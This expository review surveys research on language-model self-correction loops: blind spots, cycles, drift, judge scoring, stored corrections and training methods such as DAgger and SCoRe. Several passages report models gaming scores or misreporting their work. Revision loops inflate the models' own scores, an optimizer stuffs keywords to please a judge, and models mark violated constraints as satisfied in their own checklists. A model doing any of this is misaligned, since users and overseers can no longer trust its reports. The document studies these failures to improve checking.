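The models' confidence also became a better guide to whether their answers were good. This suggests more than stability, since it wouldn't happen if the models were only growing surer of their mistakes. But the paper accepts an earlier finding that moral self-correction is superficial, in that it does little to change the immorality measurable inside the model.

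### Errors that models miss in their own work

A model that corrects itself may stop changing its answer because it fails to correct errors in its own output that it would correct elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 equals 3 when it comes from the user, but ends the reply without correcting it when the claim is in its own text. Lack of knowledge can't explain the second result, because the model corrected the same error in the first.

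Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The errors ranged from slips on trivial questions to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

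That figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. When models saw errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a draft as another person's work therefore finds some extra errors with little effort, but misses most of those the model left uncorrected.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data that contains very few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot of this kind, but they can still share other blind spots with whatever model checks their work.

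### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

A blind spot does more damage when the loop optimizes for the corrector's score, because changes that exploit the blind spot count as improvements. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a higher score by exploiting flaws in the measure of success.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that reward hacking can happen in a revision loop without any training. They started with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model gave feedback and a score from 1 to 10, another copy revised the essay, and the process repeated five times. Human raters scored the essays using the same rubric, without seeing earlier versions.

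GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human scores and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. The two sets of scores agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but less severely, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

Much of the inflation came from the shared conversation. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that was given each essay on its own produced scores close to the human ones, so a fresh copy of the same model would have been enough to expose the problem in that experiment. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts.

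A fresh judge can still approve incorrect work. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then chose among them. When the number of programs it could choose from rose from one to 16, the share of its selections that it approved rose from about 47% to about 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The study tested selection without revision, but a loop that keeps whichever draft the judge prefers creates the same pressure to convince the judge.

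Training on a judge's verdicts creates this pressure too, and Zhou found that judges that had played no part in the training also accepted the resulting wrong answers. A panel of three models from different companies accepted 55% of them, even though all three had to agree for an answer to pass. Adding judges helps less if they all accept the same wrong answers.

There is a limit to how far a judge can overstate accuracy. If accuracy is A, the share of answers that the judge accepts is

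A × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − A) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

The judge's score can exceed the model's true accuracy, A, by at most 1 − A. The judge can overstate accuracy by at most 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but by up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. A high score therefore needs the most checking on tasks the model often gets wrong.

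The same ambiguity affects longer documents. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed research papers, and the rejected ones were revised based on those reviews. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by language models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by people. Because the same reviewers gave both the advice and the scores, we can't tell from the scores whether the papers improved or just moved closer to the reviewers' taste. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), revision guided by detailed feedback kept raising the scores a model gave to patent drafts, but the model's rankings matched a patent attorney's reasonably well on some qualities and poorly on others.

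Sometimes the exploit is easy to see. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revised an assistant's instructions to improve its scores. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, so the program had the assistant begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that this raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the assistant became no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi also points out that inflating all scores equally is harmless, because the best draft still ranks first. Errors do damage when they favor some drafts over others.

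A poor judge can also make answers worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), models revised their answers using reports from a judge that lacked the information it needed. The revisions fixed 28 violations of the original instructions but introduced 66 new ones, and the pass rate fell by 8 points. In a three-round test, the answers got worse each round.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested whether a more careful judge could make up for missing information. An AI agent repeatedly edited a website to attract more sign-ups, which were determined by simulated users the agent couldn't access. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. A stronger model that read the full text and every change judged little better, since 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups. On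 a different task, where the text contained everything needed to judge success, the same model accepted no false improvements. The study was a small pilot that simulated users with a formula based on a few features of the page, but it is still good evidence that careful reading can't replace information that isn't in the text.

### Checks that expose false settling

*A different corrector* can check the behavior. It should have information that the first one lacked, or at least reach its verdict independently. In Zhou's mathematics tests, a judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. This works only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, the same change made a larger judge more accurate but a small one less accurate. For complaint summaries, which have no single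 right answer, the manager could read the letter and list what the summary must contain before looking at the summary.

The second corrector also needs testing on cases not used to set it up. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

The usual test with a longer time limit can also serve as a different corrector. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update can raise the score on a time-limited test while lowering the true score. For example, suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update makes it solve one task in time and fail another completely. After five updates, the score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. Occasional testing with a longer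 limit would reveal the loss.

The manager can write two starting summaries of the same letter, with opposite settings on as many rules as possible, and run the loop on each. If one final summary includes the customer's name and the other doesn't, nothing in the loop is enforcing rule 3. If the final summaries agree, that is weaker evidence that the loop enforces the rule, because the model's default tendencies can lead both drafts to the same wrong result, much as GPT-5.1 gave very different Java files a similar structure.

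The manager can plant errors by breaking one rule in each of several correct summaries, then give the summaries to the program. It would flag violations of eight of the rules but miss violations of rules 3 and 7. She should also include correct summaries with unusual wording to check whether the program rejects good work. *UI-Mate* (2026) runs both kinds of test on the programs that grade its computer-using agents, using planted errors to find graders that are too lenient and valid alternatives to find those that are too strict.

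One missed error reveals a blind spot, but ruling one out takes more testing. If the program catches all 20 of a varied set of planted errors that break one rule, the manager can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of errors like those. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, as they were for the models in Tsui's tests. The manager also can't plant errors that break a rule she hasn't thought of, so someone who knows what the company wants should read some of the finished summaries without a checklist.

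## Detecting and stopping cycles and drift

Some loops never settle on an answer, even a wrong one. They cycle, repeatedly undoing their own fixes, or drift away from requirements they had already met. Either can look like ordinary progress from one round to the next, so detecting them requires keeping every version and recording which requirements each one meets.

### Signs in the log

Suppose the manager checks every version of the kettle summary against five rules: the product's name, the order number, the remedy, the hazard in the first sentence and the 60-word limit. Here are the rules that each version breaks in two invented runs:

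| Version | Run that cycles | Run that drifts |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Length | Length |
| Round 1 | Order number | Hazard |
| Round 2 | Length | Hazard |
| Round 3 | Order number | Hazard, remedy |
| Round 4 | Length | Hazard, remedy |

Counting reversals and lost requirements distinguishes the cycling run from the drifting run. A reversal occurs when a rule returns to a status it had left, such as pass, fail, pass. By round 4, the cycling run has six reversals, three for each rule, and the drifting run has none. A lost requirement is a rule that some earlier version met and the current one breaks. The cycling run has one lost requirement in every round, though not always the same one, while the drifting run goes from one to two.

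A program can also compare each version with all the earlier ones, or just the final answers if the wording varies. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, define a loop's oscillation rate as the share of tasks in which an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier but not the one in between. This catches A, B, A but misses a longer cycle such as A, B, C, A. Their overshoot rate is the share of tasks in which a round raises an estimated error score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simply told GPT-4 to reconsider its answers to 440 reasoning problems, the oscillation rate was 14.5% and the overshoot rate was 22.7%. The error score is based on the model's confidence, its checks of its reasoning and the agreement among five solutions, so a rise doesn't prove that the answer got worse.

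For longer texts, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, give formulas for global and local drift, which they call drift from origin and volatility:

drift from origin at turn t = 1 − cos(V(1), V(t))

volatility at turn t = 1 − cos(V(t − 1), V(t))

V(t) is a vector that represents the meaning of the output at turn t, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If a loop alternates between two versions of the output, volatility stays constant while drift from origin switches between zero and a fixed value.

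These measures can miss important failures. In the same study, one such measure showed little change in the code's meaning after repeated revision, even though the share of programs that passed their tests fell sharply. Counting lost requirements avoids this problem.

### Loops that undo their own fixes

Cycles appear readily when nothing outside the model confirms that a fix is needed. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs in a program. They picked 20 programming-contest problems at random and 40 C++ submissions to each, some correct and some not. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem, an average of 23. The model saw only the current program, without test results, a record of earlier rounds or a description of the problem.

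The researchers compared two ways of editing. For small edits, the model named the most important bug and gave one passage to find and its replacement, which a script applied. For whole-file rewrites, the model returned the entire program. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 7B. At temperature 0, they ended a run as soon as an earlier program reappeared. The table gives the fix and break rates per round at that temperature. Runs that started from correct submissions also have a fix rate because the model sometimes repaired what it had broken.

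| Model and kind of edit | Fix rate, correct start | Break rate, correct start | Fix rate, incorrect start | Break rate, incorrect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, small edits | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, small edits | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

By the break-even rule, a round of Gemini's small edits, at the rates in the first two columns, would help only if fewer than about 17% of the programs were correct beforehand. Whole-file rewrites broke correct programs less often, and in Gemini's runs that started from incorrect submissions, the fix rate was higher than the break rate. At temperature 0.7, small edits still broke between 19% and 39% of correct programs per round and fixed at most 2% of incorrect ones, while whole-file rewrites rarely broke or fixed a program.

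Small edits also produced more cycles, longer cycles and longer runs before the loop settled. In one two-round cycle, Gemini replaced the expression l − k + 1 with l − k, then changed it back. Both times, its explanation argued for the version it was deleting, so the explanations alone would have misled a reader. Some cycles included both correct and incorrect programs. If such a cycle has two steps, the loop alternately breaks and fixes the program, and whether the final version is correct depends on when someone stops the loop.

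An unchanged program didn't always mean that the model approved of it. Some small-edit runs stopped changing the program for trivial reasons, such as when the model misquoted the passage it wanted to replace and the script couldn't find it.

Wang-Lin and colleagues tested only two small or older models, so their rates don't show how often a current coding agent that runs tests would break working code. The models also had to guess what counted as a bug, because they weren't given a description of the problem. The results are better evidence against the stopping rule of continuing until the model finds nothing wrong. The lack of history may have encouraged cycles, because the model couldn't see that it was reversing its own edit. But having the history doesn't always prevent cycles, since most failed runs under exact feedback returned to a rejected draft even with the whole conversation available.

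Loops that use a checking program can also undo their own fixes. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) analyzed 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services and revised them up to five times. After each round, programs reported syntax errors and failed security checks, such as a check that stored data was encrypted. Regressions, in which a check passed in one version and failed in the next, occurred in 22.8% of first repair rounds, 26.6% of second, 29.5% of third and 20.8% of fifth.

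Many of these regressions may not be real losses. One check can cover several storage areas, passing for one and failing for another. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the share of runs with a regression fell from 13.8% to 3.3%. But this strict count would exclude a revision that removed encryption from nine of ten storage areas, so the rate of real harm probably lies between the two figures.

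On the looser count, 36.6% of the regressions were reversed later in the run, usually in the next round, so a single regression is a poor reason to stop. Agyekum and Santos also report that 28.5% of runs had a check that switched back and forth. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.8%, because a check can't pass, fail and pass again without regressing. The count of switches must follow a looser rule than the count of regressions, and is a less reliable estimate of how often loops undo their work.

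The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first draft to 83.1% after three rounds and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6%. A chart of the best score so far would not show this drop. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round, but each average covers a different group of runs, because a run ended once it passed every check.

A loop can also lose a correct answer without returning to an earlier version. In the forced revisions of *Looping Is Not Reliability*, 85.3% of runs had produced a correct program by the third revision, but only 69.3% still had one, so 16.0% had lost it. That share was 8.0% when the model received only a pass or fail verdict instead of a detailed report.

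One cause is feedback about a version that no longer exists. Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model programs that were already correct, with different accompanying reports, and let it revise each one once or leave it alone:

| What the model received | Correct programs broken, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Detailed report on the current program | 4 |
| A notice that no feedback was available | 10 |
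| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 17 |
| Failure report on an earlier, faulty version | 34 |

The neutral text broke half as many programs as the outdated report, so some of the damage may come from giving the model any long text to react to. In other cases the content was clearly responsible. One faulty program encoded messages by moving each letter 12 places along the alphabet, and the repaired version moved it 4 places. When given the old report, a smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

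### Revisions that lose the original requirements

Vague requests are a common source of drift. Javaji and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with four models on scientific ideas, code and mathematics, with 50 problems in each area. Some conversations used vague instructions, such as to improve the answer, and others asked for specific changes, such as faster code or a more practical idea. After the first turn, the model saw only its last output and the instruction.

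On coding tasks, the better models had their highest pass rates in the first turn, up to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4, and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Specific instructions didn't prevent the collapse, since the 90% came from conversations that asked for faster code. Under vague prompts, Claude's code also grew to more than 40 times its original length. The setup probably made the collapse worse, because the later prompts didn't include the code's requirements. A complaint summary would get worse in the same way if the manager kept asking for improvements without showing the model the complaint letter.

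Specific instructions did steer ideas. Asking for practicality raised feasibility scores, while asking for novelty raised originality at first and lowered feasibility over time. In mathematics, asking the model to explain each step in more detail kept raising accuracy through the last turns. Llama 3.1 8B reached 82% this way, compared with 34% when the prompt only asked it to improve. That result is somewhat suspect, because Gemini graded the solutions and such a small model surprisingly beat Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 76%, on olympiad-level problems.

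Restricting a model's possible outputs can also prevent drift, but it may leave the original errors in place. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six small or older models the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form and had them review their answers for up to five rounds. In the open-ended form, early revisions often corrected mistakes, but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In the multiple-choice form, the models rarely abandoned a right answer but also rarely corrected a wrong one. Accuracy mostly leveled off after the first round or two in both forms.

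*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether drift comes from forgetting, using a benchmark called DriftBench. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes such as more novelty or an extra component. After each of the first five turns, a separate copy of the conversation asked the model to restate the constraints. Every model could do this accurately, provided the reply didn't run out of space, which suggests that forgetting doesn't explain drift.

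Models could restate the constraints correctly and still stretch or break at least one in their final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which this happened ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The rates depend on the judge, and Opus classed most of the failures as constraints stretched, not broken. Human raters who examined 109 proposals found outright violations in 7.7% of those written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure, which is still far below the highest rates from the model judges.

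Drift also began early. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 42.1% of proposals violated at least one constraint after the first turn, 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. Most proposals ended with a checklist of the model's own compliance. The models marked 223 of the 229 violated constraints in these checklists as satisfied and flagged none. Some of the drift may come from following the latest message, which can request an extra component that conflicts with a limit in the brief. The models almost never pointed out such a conflict or asked to change the constraint.

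### Requirements that arrive one message at a time

The model may also receive the target in pieces. The manager may think of a new rule each time she reads a summary, so the full specification is never in one place. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 instructions for six kinds of task into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the first message asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and later ones reveal how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

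Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. The conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the extra messages gave it extra chances to succeed. Putting all the pieces into a single message kept 95.1% of the original performance, which rules out the rewording as the main cause of the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

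The models' scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, so the models mostly lost consistency rather than capability. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then build on those guesses. These earlier answers work against later corrections. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33% in a retest of models from GPT-5 onward, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

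### Matching the remedy to the cause

The log can suggest which remedy to try first:

| Sign in the log | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version met more requirements than the latest | A later round overwrote good work | Keep the best version and roll back |
| A fixed fault returns | The feedback described an old version, or nobody rechecked | Recheck every requirement on the current version |
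| Requirements from early messages disappear | They are scattered through the conversation | Restate the full specification |
| The same wrong answer survives new feedback | The model is relying on its earlier attempts | Start a fresh context |
| Parts that nobody criticized change | The model rewrites too much | Limit the size of edits |
| Two requirements take turns failing | They may conflict | Find a version that meets both, or change one |

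Rolling back protects good work but can block useful changes. Gao and colleagues tested a guard that accepted a revision only if it passed an extra set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. A small model broke 13 of 135 correct programs without the guard and none with it, but its repairs of faulty programs fell from 100 of 135 to 93. All 13 breaks came from three of the 27 tasks, so the benefit could be due to chance. On 24 real bugs from Python projects, only 27 of 1,152 attempts ended in an accepted repair, too few to judge whether such guards help.

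In CyberCorrect, removing the rollback step lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.1%, a difference of about 12 problems. It also raised the overshoot rate from 8.2% to 15.6%, but that comparison favors rollback because the rollback rule and the overshoot rate use the same error score. The rule compares each version only with the one before, so three successive increases of 0.09 would add 0.27 to the error score without triggering a rollback. A loop should compare each new version with the best so far.

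Rechecking makes a loop less likely to accept wrong work. Gao and colleagues replayed 900 recorded runs under different stopping rules. When the loop stopped as soon as the model declared its program correct, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the tests available to the model, 2.4% were wrong. The share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program also rose, from 70.3% to 77.8%. Each report should name the version it describes, so that nobody sends it back after the text has changed.

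Telling the model what the recheck found may not be enough. Kruthof had another model name the broken constraints after each turn. This lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of departures by 26.3 points but made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 235B. Agyekum and Santos suggest telling the model specifically when a check that used to pass has started to fail, but haven't tested this.

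Restating the specification helps, and it helps most in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues compared four ways of giving the same information to two models:

| How the requirements arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, with a full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
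| All in one message in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

A full list at the end of the old conversation recovered only about half of what the models had lost. The last message was nearly the same in the third and fourth rows, so most of the remaining difference must come from the earlier conversation. Reminders also worked unevenly on DriftBench, where pausing twice to review the brief lowered the rate of departures from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

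A fresh context works only if it includes a description of the intended behavior. The blind bug-fixing loop started afresh every round and still cycled, because its prompt never described what the program had to do. It is less clear whether to include the current draft. The new conversations in Laban's test had no draft, and an old draft could bring back the guesses that caused the problem. The manager could try both and check the results against the full list of rules.

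The evidence on limiting edits is mixed. In the infrastructure study, rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. The large rewrites may have caused the regressions, or difficult files may have led to both. But in the blind bug-fixing study, small edits did more damage than whole-file rewrites. That study made the model fix one bug at a time, so an edit could leave the rest of the program inconsistent until a later round. A reasonable compromise is to ask the model to leave alone whatever the report doesn't criticize, but let it make all related changes in one round.

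Making a model less likely to edit doesn't solve the problem by itself. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that was stronger when the model judged that a program had a bug. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but left every incorrect one unfixed.

None of these remedies can resolve a real conflict between requirements. A perceptron's corrections can go on forever when no weights satisfy them all, and a language model can likewise alternate between two rules when no text satisfies both. If the length and order number requirements keep failing in turn, the manager can check for a conflict by trying to write an acceptable summary herself. If she can't, she should relax one of the rules before running another round.

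## Training on corrections so that they hold on new cases

A correction fixes the behavior only if it lasts beyond the conversation and the assistant applies it to the right cases. Suppose the manager finally gets a kettle summary without the customer's name. The next letter is about a toaster, and the assistant includes that customer's name because the critique changed only the kettle summary. Even if the assistant remembers the correction, it may apply it to the wrong cases, because the corrected summary fits both a rule against all names and a rule against naming people who got hurt.

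### Three places to keep a correction

| Where the correction is | What it can affect | How to undo it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Later replies in the same session | Start a new session | The user has to repeat it |
| A stored list of rules | Any later task that loads the rule | Edit the text | The model reads the rule but doesn't follow it |
| The model's weights | Potentially every later reply | Train again or restore an old copy | Behavior that nobody corrected also changes |

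*Decision Context* (2026) gives the example of a security analyst who tells an agent to check access policies before network settings, then has to repeat this in the next session. In its experiments, stored memories worked better when they were written as instructions. Indirect signals, such as a user asking for a new answer without saying why, didn't help unless the system turned them into explicit lessons.

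Storing rules isn't enough to make models follow them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, compliance was 55.0% when models received the full list of rules and 42.5% when a memory system retrieved past corrections instead. Narrowing the full list to the relevant rules made almost no difference. Compliance rose to 70.1% when each rule came with criteria for when it applied and how to check it, and a checker used those criteria while the model worked.

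Their system, TellOnce, builds such rules from a user's corrections. In a larger test, simulated users corrected three models on eight scenarios. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the models 16 new scenarios without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of turns in which the model broke at least one of the user's preferences:

| Model | No memory | Retrieved memories | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks (TellOnce) |
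|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |

Checks removed another 15 or 16 points for every model, and task scores hardly changed. The checks in effect turned the stored rule into a corrector that sent violations back for revision before the user saw them. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones, and TellOnce used extra computation.

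A stored correction can be wrong, and then someone has to remove it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that save users' unreliable claims in their notes and rely on them in later chats. Taking a claim back in conversation lowered one agent's failure rate in later chats on the same subject only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to edit its notes lowered the rate to 30.3%. Even after two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, so someone who withdraws a correction should check the notes.

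### Counting the corrections people have to give

If a system learns from corrections, people should need to correct it less on later tasks. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training on written feedback. People without robotics expertise taught simulated and real robots by chatting with PaLM 2, a language model that wrote the robots' code. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the saved chats to predict how the rest of a chat would go, including the person's next comments. This let it generate several continuations and act on the one it predicted would succeed soonest.

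After this training, the average number of corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9, and the success rate on tasks outside the training data rose by 26.9%. The model also learned new tasks better on robots it had never controlled. The alternative, which kept the weights fixed and retrieved similar past chats, did worse on unseen tasks. That comparison used an older model, and a current one may make better use of what it retrieves.

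Stored text can produce a larger drop when the new task resembles the old one. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for a robot arm and turned each spoken-style correction, such as "grasp the cup from the top", into a reusable written skill. Six participants first taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then to stand a box upright on a shelf. They gave an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty skill library, but only 0.83 with the skills from their own earlier session, when three of the six gave none.

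The stored skills also helped without any new corrections. The robot failed the box task for all six participants without the skills and succeeded for four with them. Both failures came from people who had given only one correction on the first task, while all three who had given at least two succeeded. If a grasp happens to work the first time, nobody corrects it and the robot stores no skill, which can leave it unprepared when a similar grasp fails. With six people, these results show that transfer is possible but are little evidence of how large it usually is.

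Two earlier robot systems support the same conclusion. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) reports that its system needed half as many corrections as other code-writing methods in the first round, and few or none after two rounds. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), training on spoken corrections raised success on long two-handed tasks by 20%.

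A falling correction count can also mean that the corrector tolerates the remaining errors. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, trained a simulated robot car with artificial teachers that gave corrections only when an action was bad enough. On two of three tasks, corrections tapered off while the car was still some way from the intended behavior. A stricter teacher gave more corrections and got a better result. With the most tolerant teacher, the car learned to follow its path but not to keep away from stairs and chairs. Correction counts are therefore comparable only if the manager's standards have stayed the same.

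### Collecting corrections on the learner's own mistakes

The manager could train the assistant on perfect examples she wrote herself, but those examples would never show it how to recover from a bad start. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how much this matters when a task has many steps and each action affects what comes next.

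Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a learner trains on recordings of an expert. In the situations that the expert encountered, it picks a different action on an average fraction ε of the steps. The chance that it leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. Once it does, it may face situations that no recording covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of every remaining step, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives

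extra cost ≤ T²ε

For some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

Now suppose ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself brings about. Imagine that the learner acts for some number of steps and the expert then takes over. Letting the learner act for one more step matters only if it picks a different action there, which happens with probability ε on average. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the T steps gives

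extra cost ≤ uTε

With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 2, the first bound is 10 and the second is 0.2. Doubling the number of steps raises them to 40 and 0.4. The second bound's advantage depends on being able to recover from a mistake. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task no matter who takes over, u can be as large as T, the number of steps, and the two bounds are the same.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is their method for getting the error rate down in the right situations:

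1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far and returns to step 2.

At the end, the user keeps the version that does best on validation cases, which may not be the last one. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one version comes within a constant of the second bound. In that bound, ε is the error of the best single policy available to the learner on all the situations collected, so the guarantee is weak if the learner can't represent the expert's behavior. The proof also assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) error measure, which large neural networks don't have. DAgger therefore gives a good reason to collect certain data for language models, but it doesn't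 guarantee that they will converge.

The experiments show why more perfect examples may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller for a racing game on a person's steering. Extra laps by the person brought no improvement because they were all similar and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no examples of what to do when pressed against one. DAgger collected those examples, and the controller learned to get unstuck.

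### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem when they taught models to revise their own answers. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, then told it that there might be an error and asked it to try again. They used the records to train the model in several ways:

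| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Copying successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Copying successful corrections and right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Copying wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

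The second row is the expected result of training on examples in which the first answer is always wrong, since the model learned nothing about when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which the first answer was right cut the break rate but also made the model less likely to fix wrong answers.

Part of the problem was that training changed the model's own first answers. As training on the pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. In a programming test, training on pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but revising its own programs lowered the trained model's score by 1.8 points.

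Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, removes this mismatch but has another weakness. A model can earn just as much on the training problems by giving the best first answer it can and then never changing it. SCoRe first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for the second of

α · (r₂ − r₁)

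where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fix earns the bonus and a break costs the same amount. Without the bonus, the gain from revising fell from 4.4 points to 2.6. These are old models, and Kumar and colleagues trained them for only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether a second or third round would help.

In newer work, the reward depends partly on keeping right answers right. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, train a 7-billion-parameter model to repair programs. A repair gets a reward of 1 if the program now passes the test it had failed and still passes every test it passed before, and 0 otherwise. The same model also learns to read the repaired program and write tests that expose its remaining bugs. The researchers then train it again to repair those bugs, so later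 corrections apply to the model's own earlier work, as in DAgger.

On four sets of programming problems, the system solved 34.7% on average, about 40% to 50% more than other methods built on the same model. It also solved more than a model over four times its size that had no special training. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the rule against breakage contributed. The rule also protects only what the tests cover.

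### How few examples can change a behavior

A small amount of training sometimes has a broad effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, and the model also began to give malicious or illegal advice on subjects unrelated to code. Training on incorrect advice in other fields had the same effect. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

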